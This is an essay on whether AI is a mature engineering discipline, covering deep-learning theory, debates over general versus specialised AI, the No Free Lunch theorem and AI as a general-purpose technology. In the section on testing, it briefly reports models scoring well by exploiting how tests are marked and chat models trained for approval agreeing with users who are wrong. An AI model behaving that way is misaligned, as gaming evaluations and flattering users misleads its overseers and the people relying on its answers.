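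But James Watt, whom LeCun defends against being criticised "for not being Carnot", did more than try things until they worked. In the 1760s, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine at the University of Glasgow, he measured its steam use and found that it was several times what was needed to fill the cylinder. He worked out that the cold water used to condense the steam on every stroke also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next load of steam was wasted in reheating it. He solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Watt had no general theory of heat, but he did the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht were asking for. The steam engine did come before its theory, as LeCun says, but Watt's work supports his opponents' view of how a good engineer works until a theory exists.

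Theory later gave engineers a limit to measure steam engines against. Carnot's reasoning, in its later form, implies that an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of the cold and hot sides, measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 100°C and 20°C can therefore be at most about 21% efficient. With steam at 200°C, the limit is about 38%. An engineer who knows this can calculate how much an engine could still improve, and knows that hotter steam would raise the limit. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence.

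Some of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Radio preceded information theory, but it followed Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves before anyone had produced them on purpose. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone built an electronic one. Theory has sometimes come before invention and sometimes after it, so the past does not show that AI must have a theory before it can advance, or that one will certainly follow.

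Cryptography is a more worrying precedent. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon, and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theoretical basis. For centuries people relied on ciphers that had survived every known attack, until someone found a new one. A steam engine that pumps well today will probably pump well tomorrow, because nobody is searching for the conditions under which it fails. A cipher's past record is much weaker evidence that it will keep working, as is an AI system's when people are looking for ways to misuse it.

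### The theory of deep learning in 2026

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is now emerging, though they describe current understanding as primitive and say theory has little role in everyday practice. They expect it to resemble mechanics. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's average error, without explaining every weight, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

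Their best-known example is the scaling law. As developers use more computation *C*, a network's error on new data falls roughly as

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A developer can measure *a* and *b* on small training runs and predict the result of a large one. But nobody knows why the error follows this kind of curve, and no theory can reliably predict *b* from the data and the network's design. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which were also accurate long before anyone could explain them. The error is an average, usually over predictions of the next word, and a lower value isn't enough to tell which new tasks a model will be able to do, which is what most people want to know about general AI.

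Researchers have got further in explaining another case. During training, a computer repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the moves. If a weight is at distance *x* from its best value and the error is ½*λx*², where *λ* measures how sharply the error curves, each move multiplies *x* by 1 − *ηλ*. When *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, that factor is below −1, so the weight overshoots its best value by more each time and training should fail.

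In real networks trained on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature of the error rises to about 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, and then stays there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Theorists can now explain why the curvature stops rising. When the weights begin to overshoot, their oscillation pushes the network towards a region where the error curves less. Theorists have also proved that the curvature rises in simplified networks, but they cannot yet explain how much it rises in realistic ones.

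Theory already has some practical uses. Researchers studied what happens as networks become infinitely wide and worked out how to adjust the learning rate for a bigger model. A company can therefore find good settings on a small model and transfer them to a larger one.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which internal parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. They have found many convincing mechanisms, but Simon and colleagues call the subject "largely a qualitative science", because it depends more on human judgement than on general laws. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. A biologist usually knows whether to look for an answer in molecules, cells or organs, but it is often unclear whether a neural network's behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction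 of layers, the training process or the data.

Sceptics object that people have sought such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that major sciences usually took at least that long, and that researchers can now observe much more. They can record every weight at every step of training, whereas steam engineers could not track individual molecules. This is a good reason to expect more laws like the scaling law. It is less clear that those laws would together explain how a language model plans or reasons, and Simon and colleagues expect such an explanation to take considerable time.

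### Craft, commerce and engineering

Mary Shaw, a software researcher at Carnegie Mellon, studied how older engineering fields had developed and asked whether software was following them. In her account, a field begins as a craft, in which talented people get results by intuition and skill. When demand grows, the field moves to commercial production, which requires repeatable procedures and management. It becomes professional engineering when practitioners can base their designs on codified scientific knowledge. In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, Shaw (1990) concluded that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one.

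In a later talk, which InfoQ (2015) summarised, Shaw listed four characteristics of engineering. They can be used to place AI:

| Characteristic of engineering | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People make deliberate trade-offs because time, knowledge and resources are limited | Largely present. Scaling laws help developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more data |
| Codified knowledge, preferably science, shapes designs | Partly present. Theory helps with some training settings, but people found most methods by trial and error |
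| Reference materials make experience available to others | Partly present. Many papers and models are public, but leading companies keep important methods secret |
| Analysis of a design predicts how the product will behave | Present for average error, mostly absent for abilities and failures |

AI is clearly in commercial production, but it has reached professional engineering in only a few respects. Shaw also remarks in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software* that engineering lets ordinary people do what once required virtuosos. Millions of ordinary people can now use a language model, but training a leading one still takes rare skill, much of which nobody has written down.

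Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains how AI could get this far with so little science. He distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (systems that perform reliably). He argues that testing in AI substitutes for scientific understanding, whereas in aeronautics it confirms that an aircraft behaves as a well-understood theory implies. Testing can play this role in AI because developers can train a system directly to improve its score and try again quickly, while ethics and patients' safety prevent doctors from experimenting so freely.

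Symbolic AI programs, by contrast, were easy to explain but brittle. A field can therefore understand its machines well and still be unable to make them useful.

Testing is a good substitute for theory only when the tests resemble the real task. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to detect grass. A model may also score well because its training data included the test's questions, or because it exploits the way the test is marked. Chat models trained to earn people's approval, for example, tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

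Nguyen thinks this matters more for making AI safe than for making it more capable. A company that wants a model to do more tasks can test it on those tasks. But no set of passed tests is enough to ensure that a powerful model will never help build a biological weapon. For that, the company needs to understand what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. In Nguyen's view, a mature field could predict such behaviour, and failures such as invented facts would be so rare that users no longer expected them. AI is a long way from this, even though GPT-6 Astra does very well on many benchmarks. General AI could therefore arrive while the field is still immature in Shaw's sense.

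### General AI as a goal for the field

If a clear measure did so much for AI, the lack of an agreed measure for general AI is a problem. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should give up general AI as the field's guiding aim. They don't offer their own definition, because their point is that the existing ones conflict.

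Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe several "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. People who share the word assume that they share a goal. A vague goal leads to bad experiments, because almost any result can count as progress and researchers can decide afterwards what they were testing. People who define AGI present their values as technical facts. OpenAI, for instance, treats economic value as what matters in its definition. Luck and incentives can make a goal popular without good reason. Calling a system "general" also lets its makers put off deciding what it is for and whether it is good enough for that purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

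Koch and Peterson's history gives this argument considerable support. Researchers who pursued intelligence in general split into camps that could not settle their differences. The field made steady progress on transcribing speech and labelling images, and the methods developed for those tasks led to language models. Koch and Peterson draw the same lesson, that machines came to pass the Turing test through work on commercial tasks and not through a theory of the mind.

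The best reply is from Nguyen, who agrees that "AGI" is overloaded but proposes turning its definitions into tests. Researchers could then make progress towards general AI without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence, just as speech researchers did without agreeing on a theory of language. A system could also do well on every task on the critics' list of specific goals and still be unable to learn a new one, a failure that only someone interested in generality would think to test for.

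ARC Prize did this with its games, which exposed a weakness in the models of early 2026. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had been sceptical of ARC Prize's earlier tests, which they expected to become one more contest for high scores. Both sides were partly right about ARC-AGI-3, since developers did compete for the top score, but their models also learned to do something they could not do before. A definition of general AI can therefore lead to a useful benchmark, though even ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

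## Specialisation of researchers and of AI systems

Researchers in a field can specialise without its products becoming specialised. Chip designers, display engineers and programmers have very different skills, and none of them could build a personal computer alone, but the computer they build together can run almost any program. Some people expect the future of AI to lie in specialised systems and not in general AI, because AI advanced quickly once its researchers concentrated on separate tasks, such as transcribing speech and labelling images, and because other fields have also divided as they grew. This expectation often combines the claim that researchers specialise as knowledge accumulates with the claim that a field's products become specialised, and only the claim about products is a problem for general AI.

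### Why researchers specialise

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out that each new researcher has to learn what earlier ones discovered, and that this takes longer as discoveries accumulate. He calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest. The development of the microprocessor is an example of the second response. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who did.

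Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The average age at first invention rose by about eight months per decade, although Jones could find birth dates for only about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change field between patents.

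Jones also compared fields, measuring how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more knowledge behind them, teams were larger and inventors changed field less often. Drug patents, for example, had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Surprisingly, inventors in the fields with more knowledge behind them did not generally start later. The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of 36 fields.

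Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. If one field required many more years of study than another and paid no better, fewer people would enter it. People therefore end up studying for about the same amount of time in every field. In the model, the amount of study required depends on *b* × *D*, where *D* is the depth of knowledge in the field and *b* is the breadth a person learns. If *b* × *D* is the same in every field, someone in a field twice as deep learns half the breadth.

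More recent evidence suggests that the burden is still growing. In *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), a talk for the San Francisco Fed, Jones presented a study of researchers who moved away from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact their new papers tended to have, and this drop was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

AI researchers are under the same pressure to specialise. Three people built AlexNet in 2012, while the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 34 authors. But the burden of knowledge exists because people learn slowly and can pass on their expertise only by teaching. A developer can train one AI system on much of what people have written and then copy it as often as necessary. Jones similarly argues that an AI trained this way can combine ideas from many more fields than any person can. The burden of knowledge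 is therefore a poor reason to expect AI systems to specialise.

### How AI split up and came back together

AI research also split into subfields for reasons specific to AI. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013), a student essay on the history of AI, emphasises the lack of an agreed theory and a change in funding. New researchers came from philosophy, psychology, statistics, engineering and other subjects, and brought different problems and standards. In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment pressured DARPA to fund research with a direct military purpose. By the end of the 1970s many AI researchers worked in subfields such as speech recognition, computer vision and expert systems. Most researchers came to believe that a general intelligence could later be built by combining programs that solved the separate problems.

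Each subfield developed its own methods. Vision researchers wrote programs that summarised the directions of the edges in each part of an image. Language researchers built statistical models of which words occur together. Planning researchers described each action by what must be true before it and what it changes, and searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Robotics researchers had to control motors and deal with unreliable sensors. An expert in one subfield could often learn little from the technical work of another.

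Deep learning reunited much of this work in two steps. Neural networks first replaced the hand-designed methods, but developers still used different designs for different data. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, for images, and recurrent networks, which read one item after another, for text and speech. Then the transformer began to replace both. A transformer processes a sequence of pieces, so a developer can cut an image into small squares and treat them much like words. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses these two steps as evidence that one kind of learner can do many jobs. It reports that transformers can handle every task in its comparison, each of which once had its own kind of program.

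This convergence is also part of the narrowing of research methods that Koch and Peterson describe. Researchers still went on specialising while their main product became more general, a combination also seen in the personal computer. A vision researcher and a language researcher may now use the same kind of network, but someone still has to know how to collect the data, keep a huge training run stable or test the finished model.

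### Intelligence as many tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a reason to expect specialised products whatever researchers do. His argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019, goes roughly like this:

1. In industry, education and most other areas, most of the value of tools comes from the many specific ones, and little comes from the few general ones.
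2. Intelligence is also a collection of tools, none of them fully general.
3. So nobody should expect to get most of the way to human-level AI by discovering a few powerful methods.

The first premise is plausible. A hospital depends on thousands of particular drugs, instruments and procedures, and no single one accounts for much of what it can do. Hanson supports the second by pointing to the brain. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he thinks the brain contains many modules with different structures, and that a single task may use many of them. Improving one module then makes only a small difference to the whole. He compares this to an economy, in which better software gave Google a large advantage in its own industry but not in farming or construction.

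He suspects that people who disagree have an academic picture of intelligence. They think of a mathematician like John von Neumann and assume that a few elegant principles must explain such a mind, as a few laws explain much of physics.

In the same conversation, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested instead that a few insights might help indirectly, by letting an AI quickly learn how to improve at many things. The finished system could then be as complicated as Hanson expects even if the method that produced it was simple. Language models fit this description well, since they gain many separate abilities just by learning to predict the next word.

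Hanson could therefore be right that intelligence consists of many specific abilities but wrong about how developers have to produce them. His first premise is about tools that people invented one at a time. If a single training process can produce thousands of specific abilities, it is as valuable as all of them together. Hanson could correctly answer that the process itself needed many small innovations, but these improved a general learner and did not have to supply each ability separately.

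### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler (2019) agrees with Hanson that AI will consist of many parts, but thinks that the parts could add up to general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he criticises the common assumption that a very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, designing an aircraft or proving a theorem. Each service has a limited job and can call on narrower services to do parts of it.

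General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to learn new things, which a fixed list of services doesn't have. Drexler therefore treats the development of new services as a service too. In a person, the same brain learns a skill and then uses it, but in software one system can develop an ability for another to use. If a shipping company wanted to predict when ice would close a port, a development service could find out what the company needs, gather data, and train, test and deliver a forecasting model. The forecasting model would never have to learn anything else. The development service would itself rely on others that propose designs, write code, look for security flaws and criticise the results. This fits Drexler's expectation that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic". Together these services could produce almost any ability, although no single one would be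 a general agent.

He offers this as a description of how engineers already build software, by dividing a large job into parts with clear connections between them. He also offers it as advice, because he thinks systems with limited tasks are easier to control than one powerful agent. Its accuracy as a forecast depends on whether such systems can compete with a unified one.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes several critics who doubt that specialised services can match a single general system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees that services will probably come first, because structured systems need less computation. But he expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build one, because end-to-end training has repeatedly beaten structured approaches, as in computer vision and language processing. In end-to-end training, a developer adjusts the whole system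 at once to improve the final result. In a structured system for recognising speech, one part might identify sounds and pass its best guesses to another that chooses words. If the first part discards a clue that the second could have used, the second cannot get it back. A system trained end to end can learn to keep such clues. Another critic adds that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services which need similar abilities would be more efficient as one system.

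Hanson answers with the theory of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous companies, but most scholars today do not think firms would become huge even without regulation. Economists explain the size of firms partly by asking whether a company should make something itself or buy it. Making it is better if the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions or is hard to cover in a contract. Otherwise, smaller, separate firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics are repeating the old mistake of underestimating how hard it is to run a huge firm or build a large program without much internal structure. He adds that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure, and that broader ones will need more.

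This is a good reason to doubt that one company or one giant agent will do everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that one model can do many jobs. A large firm is hard to run partly because its staff are specialists, for the reasons Jones gives, and no manager can know everything they know. A model that has learned both law and accounting can use them together without a contract or a meeting.

Drexler later changed part of his view. Looking back at his report after GPT-4 came out, he wrote that he had expected separate systems to provide separate services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this considerably weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. But he thought his services model still described AI fairly well, because developers use further training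 and instructions to adapt general models to particular jobs. In his view, generality makes specialisation easier. "Services" in this later sense are roles that one model can fill, which makes Drexler's forecast easier to defend but much less at odds with general AI.

### The argument that specialised systems win

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, oppose generality more directly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people are not generally intelligent either. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but computers play far better, and a program that beats him is not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder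 and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

The group gives several reasons to expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones, and concludes that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". In biology, a trait that helps a species in one environment often harms it in another, so natural selection tends to favour species that fit their local conditions closely. Markets similarly remove products that are too expensive or unreliable for the jobs customers care about. An AI system also has limited resources, so the more tasks it takes on, the less it has for each. Training a network on several tasks can even make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same weights, an effect known as negative transfer. Finally, the group cites the No Free Lunch theorem,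 according to which no learning method is best for every problem.

The comparison with biology is weak because an animal has only one body. A finch with a beak for cracking seeds can't keep a second one for catching insects. But a developer can adapt one copy of a general model to law and another to medicine, and still have the original.

Markets punish bad products, but they also reward companies for spreading a cost over many customers. Suppose training a specialised system for any one of ten tasks costs 1 unit, and 80% of what each system must learn, such as the meanings of words, is the same for all ten. Ten separate systems cost 10 units. A general system that learns the common part once costs 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 units. A customer who needs only one task and must pay for the whole system should choose the specialised one, but a company with one customer for each task can recover the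 cost of the general system by charging each of them 0.28. If the tasks have only 10% in common, the general system costs 9.1 units, and a little negative transfer could easily cancel out the saving.

The argument from limited resources therefore depends on how much different tasks have in common. The No Free Lunch theorem is important to the group's case because a theorem that ruled out shared learning would settle the question.

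### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The version that Goldfeder and colleagues cite comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, and concerns search. Let *X* be a finite set of options and *Y* a finite set of scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each option a score. A search algorithm tries one option after another, never the same one twice, and uses the scores it has found to choose the next. For any two such algorithms *A* and *B*, any number of trials *m* and any sequence of scores *y*,

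Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where each sum covers every possible function from *X* to *Y*. If all these functions are equally likely, the two algorithms have the same chance of finding any given sequence of scores, and so the same average performance by any measure based on those scores. An algorithm that tries to climb towards high scores does no better than one that tries to avoid them.

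David Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples, and a small case shows why. Suppose a program has studied some emails and must now label ten new ones as spam or not spam. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of correct answers. If every possible rule for labelling emails is equally likely, the program can learn nothing about the new emails from those it has studied, so all 1,024 sets remain equally likely. For every set on which it would get eight right, there is an opposite set on which it would get two right, so its average is five out of ten, whatever method it uses.

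The no-free-lunch theorems depend on the assumption that every rule is equally likely. If that were true, past spam would be no guide to future spam, and nobody could learn anything. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorems to argue that general-purpose algorithms cannot exist, and proves that this conclusion fails if simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones.

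Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show how restrictive the assumption is. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally on average only when the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which option gets which score in any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. Sets of real problems rarely have this property. If the options are places on a map and the scores are their heights, shuffling turns hills and valleys into random noise, which is not a possible landscape. Few of the mathematically possible sets have the property either. With two possible scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of problems are closed under permutation when there are three options, and 31 of 65,535 when there are four.

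Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data has the structure that a general learner needs. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them. Almost all random strings have high complexity. The chance that a program could shorten a random string of bits by 20 bits or more is at most 2⁻¹⁹, about one in 500,000. Yet the researchers greatly compressed the labels in real collections of images and tables, so those labels were clearly not a random sample of all possible labels.

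They also tested networks on data their designers never had in mind. They rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned from the tables even though these had none of the spatial patterns of a photograph. The researchers could also prove limits on the networks' errors that accounted for most of their performance. In another test, GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that simple formulas generate, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even language models with random weights, before any training, gave higher probabilities to simple sequences. Neural networks seem to be generally biased towards simple patterns, and data from very different fields seems to contain them.

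Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing real problems are not a uniform sample does not by itself justify any algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how closely it fits the problems that actually occur, and someone has to give a reason to think that it fits. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which a scientist holds back some of the data and chooses the method that predicts that data best. Without an assumption about the world, nobody can prove that this works better than choosing the method that predicts it worst. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments support the necessary assumption but don't prove it.

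Wolpert's warning applies to specialised systems as well. Averaged over all possible problems, a program designed for proteins does no better than a general one, or than guessing. It does better on proteins only because its designers fitted it to them, and a general learner may fit them too if proteins share enough structure with other things it has learned. The theorem gives no reason to prefer specialised systems on the tasks people care about. It does count against definitions of general intelligence that require success at anything computable, and Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise such definitions, but general AI needs to cover only the tasks that people can do or learn.

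The group's goal is closer to general AI than their paper's title suggests. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns. If general AI includes systems that can learn a task, not only those that can already do it, this would easily qualify. The disagreement is partly about the word "general" and partly about whether such a system should be one model or a collection of specialised modules, a question the theorem cannot settle.

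### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. As Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it, methods that improve with more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The statistical system that won the early speech competitions is a good example.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson of Sutton's essay, which people sometimes cite as an argument for general systems, but they still favour specialisation. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they think the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. They are right that a system can need little human knowledge and still be specialised. A network that learns chess by playing millions of games against itself may use very little human knowledge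 of chess, but it can do nothing else.

But Sutton's lesson removes one of the old reasons for building separate systems. When a program's performance depended on expert knowledge, a medical program needed doctors and a translation program needed linguists, so there was little to gain from combining the two. Once the same training method works for both, a developer can combine the data and see whether performance improves. Shah's claim about end-to-end training goes further than Sutton's, because it also covers how much structure a finished system should have, not only where its knowledge comes from.

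### General and specialised systems in late 2026

Predicting the shape of a protein is still the best example of a task that suits a specialised system. AlphaFold's developers chose its design and training data for that one purpose. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that the benefits of AI vary between fields and between stages of research. They cite AlphaFold as a strong aid to design, while tools that suggest research questions help in subtler ways. A general model can be useful to a biologist without outperforming AlphaFold, because it can work out what the biologist wants to know, run AlphaFold and explain the result. This is close to what Drexler described, except that a general model does the coordinating.

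Nobody could build a separate system in advance for each game in ARC-AGI-3, because players have to discover the rules. Yet GPT-6 Astra, the same model that writes software and solves mathematical problems, did well on them. A specialised system has the advantage when the task is known beforehand, stays much the same, and is valuable enough to justify the cost of a separate system. Much office work meets none of these conditions. General models have not mastered this work, but there is no obvious specialised alternative for a job that changes from day to day.

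Specialisation also occurs inside general models. In an ordinary neural network, every weight helps process every word. In a "mixture of experts", some layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each word. If a layer has 64 experts and the router chooses two, only one thirty-second of the layer's expert weights help process that word. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an admission that broad ability requires specialised parts.

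The experts in a mixture-of-experts model do differ, but nobody assigns one to law and another to chemistry. The router and the experts learn the division during training, and it need not match any human subject. The experts also share the rest of the network. Developers have another reason to use them, because they let a model have more weights without needing more computation for each word. A mixture of experts therefore supports the view that a general system benefits from internal structure, as Hanson also expects, but not the view that people should build separate systems for separate jobs.

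Teams of AI agents have a more visible division of labour. One agent may plan a project, several others write parts of a program, and another look for mistakes. Often all the agents are copies of the same model with different instructions. They divide the work because several copies can work at once, each copy can process only a limited amount of material at a time, and a separate reviewer may notice errors that the author missed. Hoff and Faggin, by contrast, divided their work because each knew only one subject. Drexler also expected AI services to check one another's work. His prediction that roles would be divided has held up better than his original expectation that different systems would fill them.

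A general model adapted to many jobs fits the historical pattern in that products become specialised in use. A legal assistant and a coding assistant built on the same model, for example, can have different instructions, tools and extra training. But such a model is evidence against the expectation that developers must build a separate system for each kind of work, which would make general AI unlikely if it were true. Computers developed in a similar way, with one general machine and many specialised programs. The main difference is that people had to write those programs, whereas a general model already has much of the ability that each job requires.

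How much an adapted model counts as progress towards general AI depends on how much of the adapting it does itself. If it can learn a job from instructions and experience, as a new employee does, the ability to learn is the model's own. When engineers have to collect new data and retrain the model for every job, they supply part of that ability. Astra does not retain what it learns from one task to the next, so people still have to do much of the adapting for a job that takes a person months to learn.

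## Whether AI is a general-purpose technology like steam and electricity

Engineers who adapt a general model for a law firm or a hospital are doing a kind of work that earlier technologies also required. Factory owners did it for electric motors, and programmers did it for computers. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a class of "general purpose technologies" that depend on such work by their users. Economists have since used the idea to explain why some great inventions took decades to make people richer. AI seems to belong to this class, but "general" means something different in "general AI", and people who argue about how fast AI will change the economy often confuse the two meanings.

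### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria

By Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria, a general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and leads its users to invent more. Steam, electricity and computing all meet these criteria. The computing figures below come from *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, 2021).

| Technology | Spread | Improvement | Inventions by users |
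|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Mine pumps, then mills, railways and ships | Watt's separate condenser, then high-pressure engines | Locomotives, steamships, steam-driven printing presses |
| Electricity | Lighting, then factories, transport and homes | Larger power stations and cheaper current | Machines with their own motors, new factory layouts, household appliances |
| Computing | Military and space projects, then more than two billion PCs | Processors about 400,000 times faster since 1971 | Spreadsheets, online shops, computer-aided design |

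Some very useful inventions are not general-purpose technologies. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Martin Baily and colleagues give the light bulb as an example. It raised output by letting people work after dark, but the gain stopped growing once most workplaces had bulbs. The dynamo, or electric generator, kept raising productivity because people kept finding new uses for electricity.

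The need for inventions by users also explains the delay. Suppose an industry's gain is *z* × *T*, where *z* is the quality of the core technology and *T* is how far the industry has redesigned its work around it. Improving *z* from 1 to 2 adds one unit of gain where *T* is 1, but three units where *T* is 3. Redesign is also worth more when the technology is better. Because each makes the other more valuable, growth can continue for decades, but it can also be slow to start. Makers of motors have little reason to improve them while few factories use them well, and factories have little reason to rebuild around motors that are still poor. Whoever invests first also passes part of the benefit to the other side, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both sides to invest too little.

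Even the best-known general-purpose technologies differ. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* compares how the US economy reacted to electricity and to information technology. Electricity spread more broadly, while information technology seems more "revolutionary" and came with a stronger slowdown in productivity. Past cases therefore give better grounds for expecting some delay than for predicting its length.

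### What factories had to rebuild

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shaft rather than in the order of the work. They often built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and they had to keep the whole system turning even if only a few machines were in use. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor still had all these problems and gained little.

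The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order the work required, switch off idle ones, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the ceiling no longer had to support heavy shafts. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that workers also gained autonomy, so factories had to change how they hired and trained people. Nobody could work all this out in advance, so different industries had to experiment.

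The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

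The forty years also reflect causes other than the time people needed to redesign factories. Many old buildings still worked, and scrapping them early would have lost money, so fast-growing industries that needed new plants anyway electrified sooner. Utility electricity also had to become cheaper. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, says the wider change had to wait until after 1914–17, when looser regulation let manufacturers experiment. AI could avoid some of these causes of delay but face others.

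Steam took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added little to British productivity growth before about 1830, more than sixty years after Watt invented his separate condenser.

### The evidence that AI qualifies

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve say AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology. They point to high and growing use, new products such as coding assistants, search tools and chips, and rapid improvement in the models. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

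Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis (2023) looked for general-purpose technologies using online job postings, which show who is hiring people to work with a technology while it is still new. They checked this approach against older methods that use patents. Among the emerging technologies they compared, machine learning and related data-science tools were relatively likely to be general-purpose technologies.

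Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. They also estimated that workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster, at the same quality, with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on the model. The difference is a rough measure of how much depended on complementary inventions. These estimates were judgements about what was possible rather than measurements of time saved, and they predate today's models.

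The evidence is weakest for inventions by users. Most of the Federal Reserve staff's examples come from the technology industry, whereas it was largely the manufacturers using electricity who made it profitable. There are some examples from other industries, such as farming, where OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. But there is better evidence that hospitals, builders and farms use AI than that they have redesigned their work around it.

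### Two meanings of "general"

"General-purpose" refers to how widely industries use a technology, while the "general" in "general AI" refers to the range of tasks that a system can do or learn. Electricity reaches nearly every building but has no intelligence. A general AI that its makers kept in the laboratory would not be a general-purpose technology.

General AI also differs from electricity in who makes the complementary inventions. Engineers and owners had to design factories to use electric motors, but a general AI could itself study how a company works, propose a better arrangement, write the software and explain the changes to the staff.

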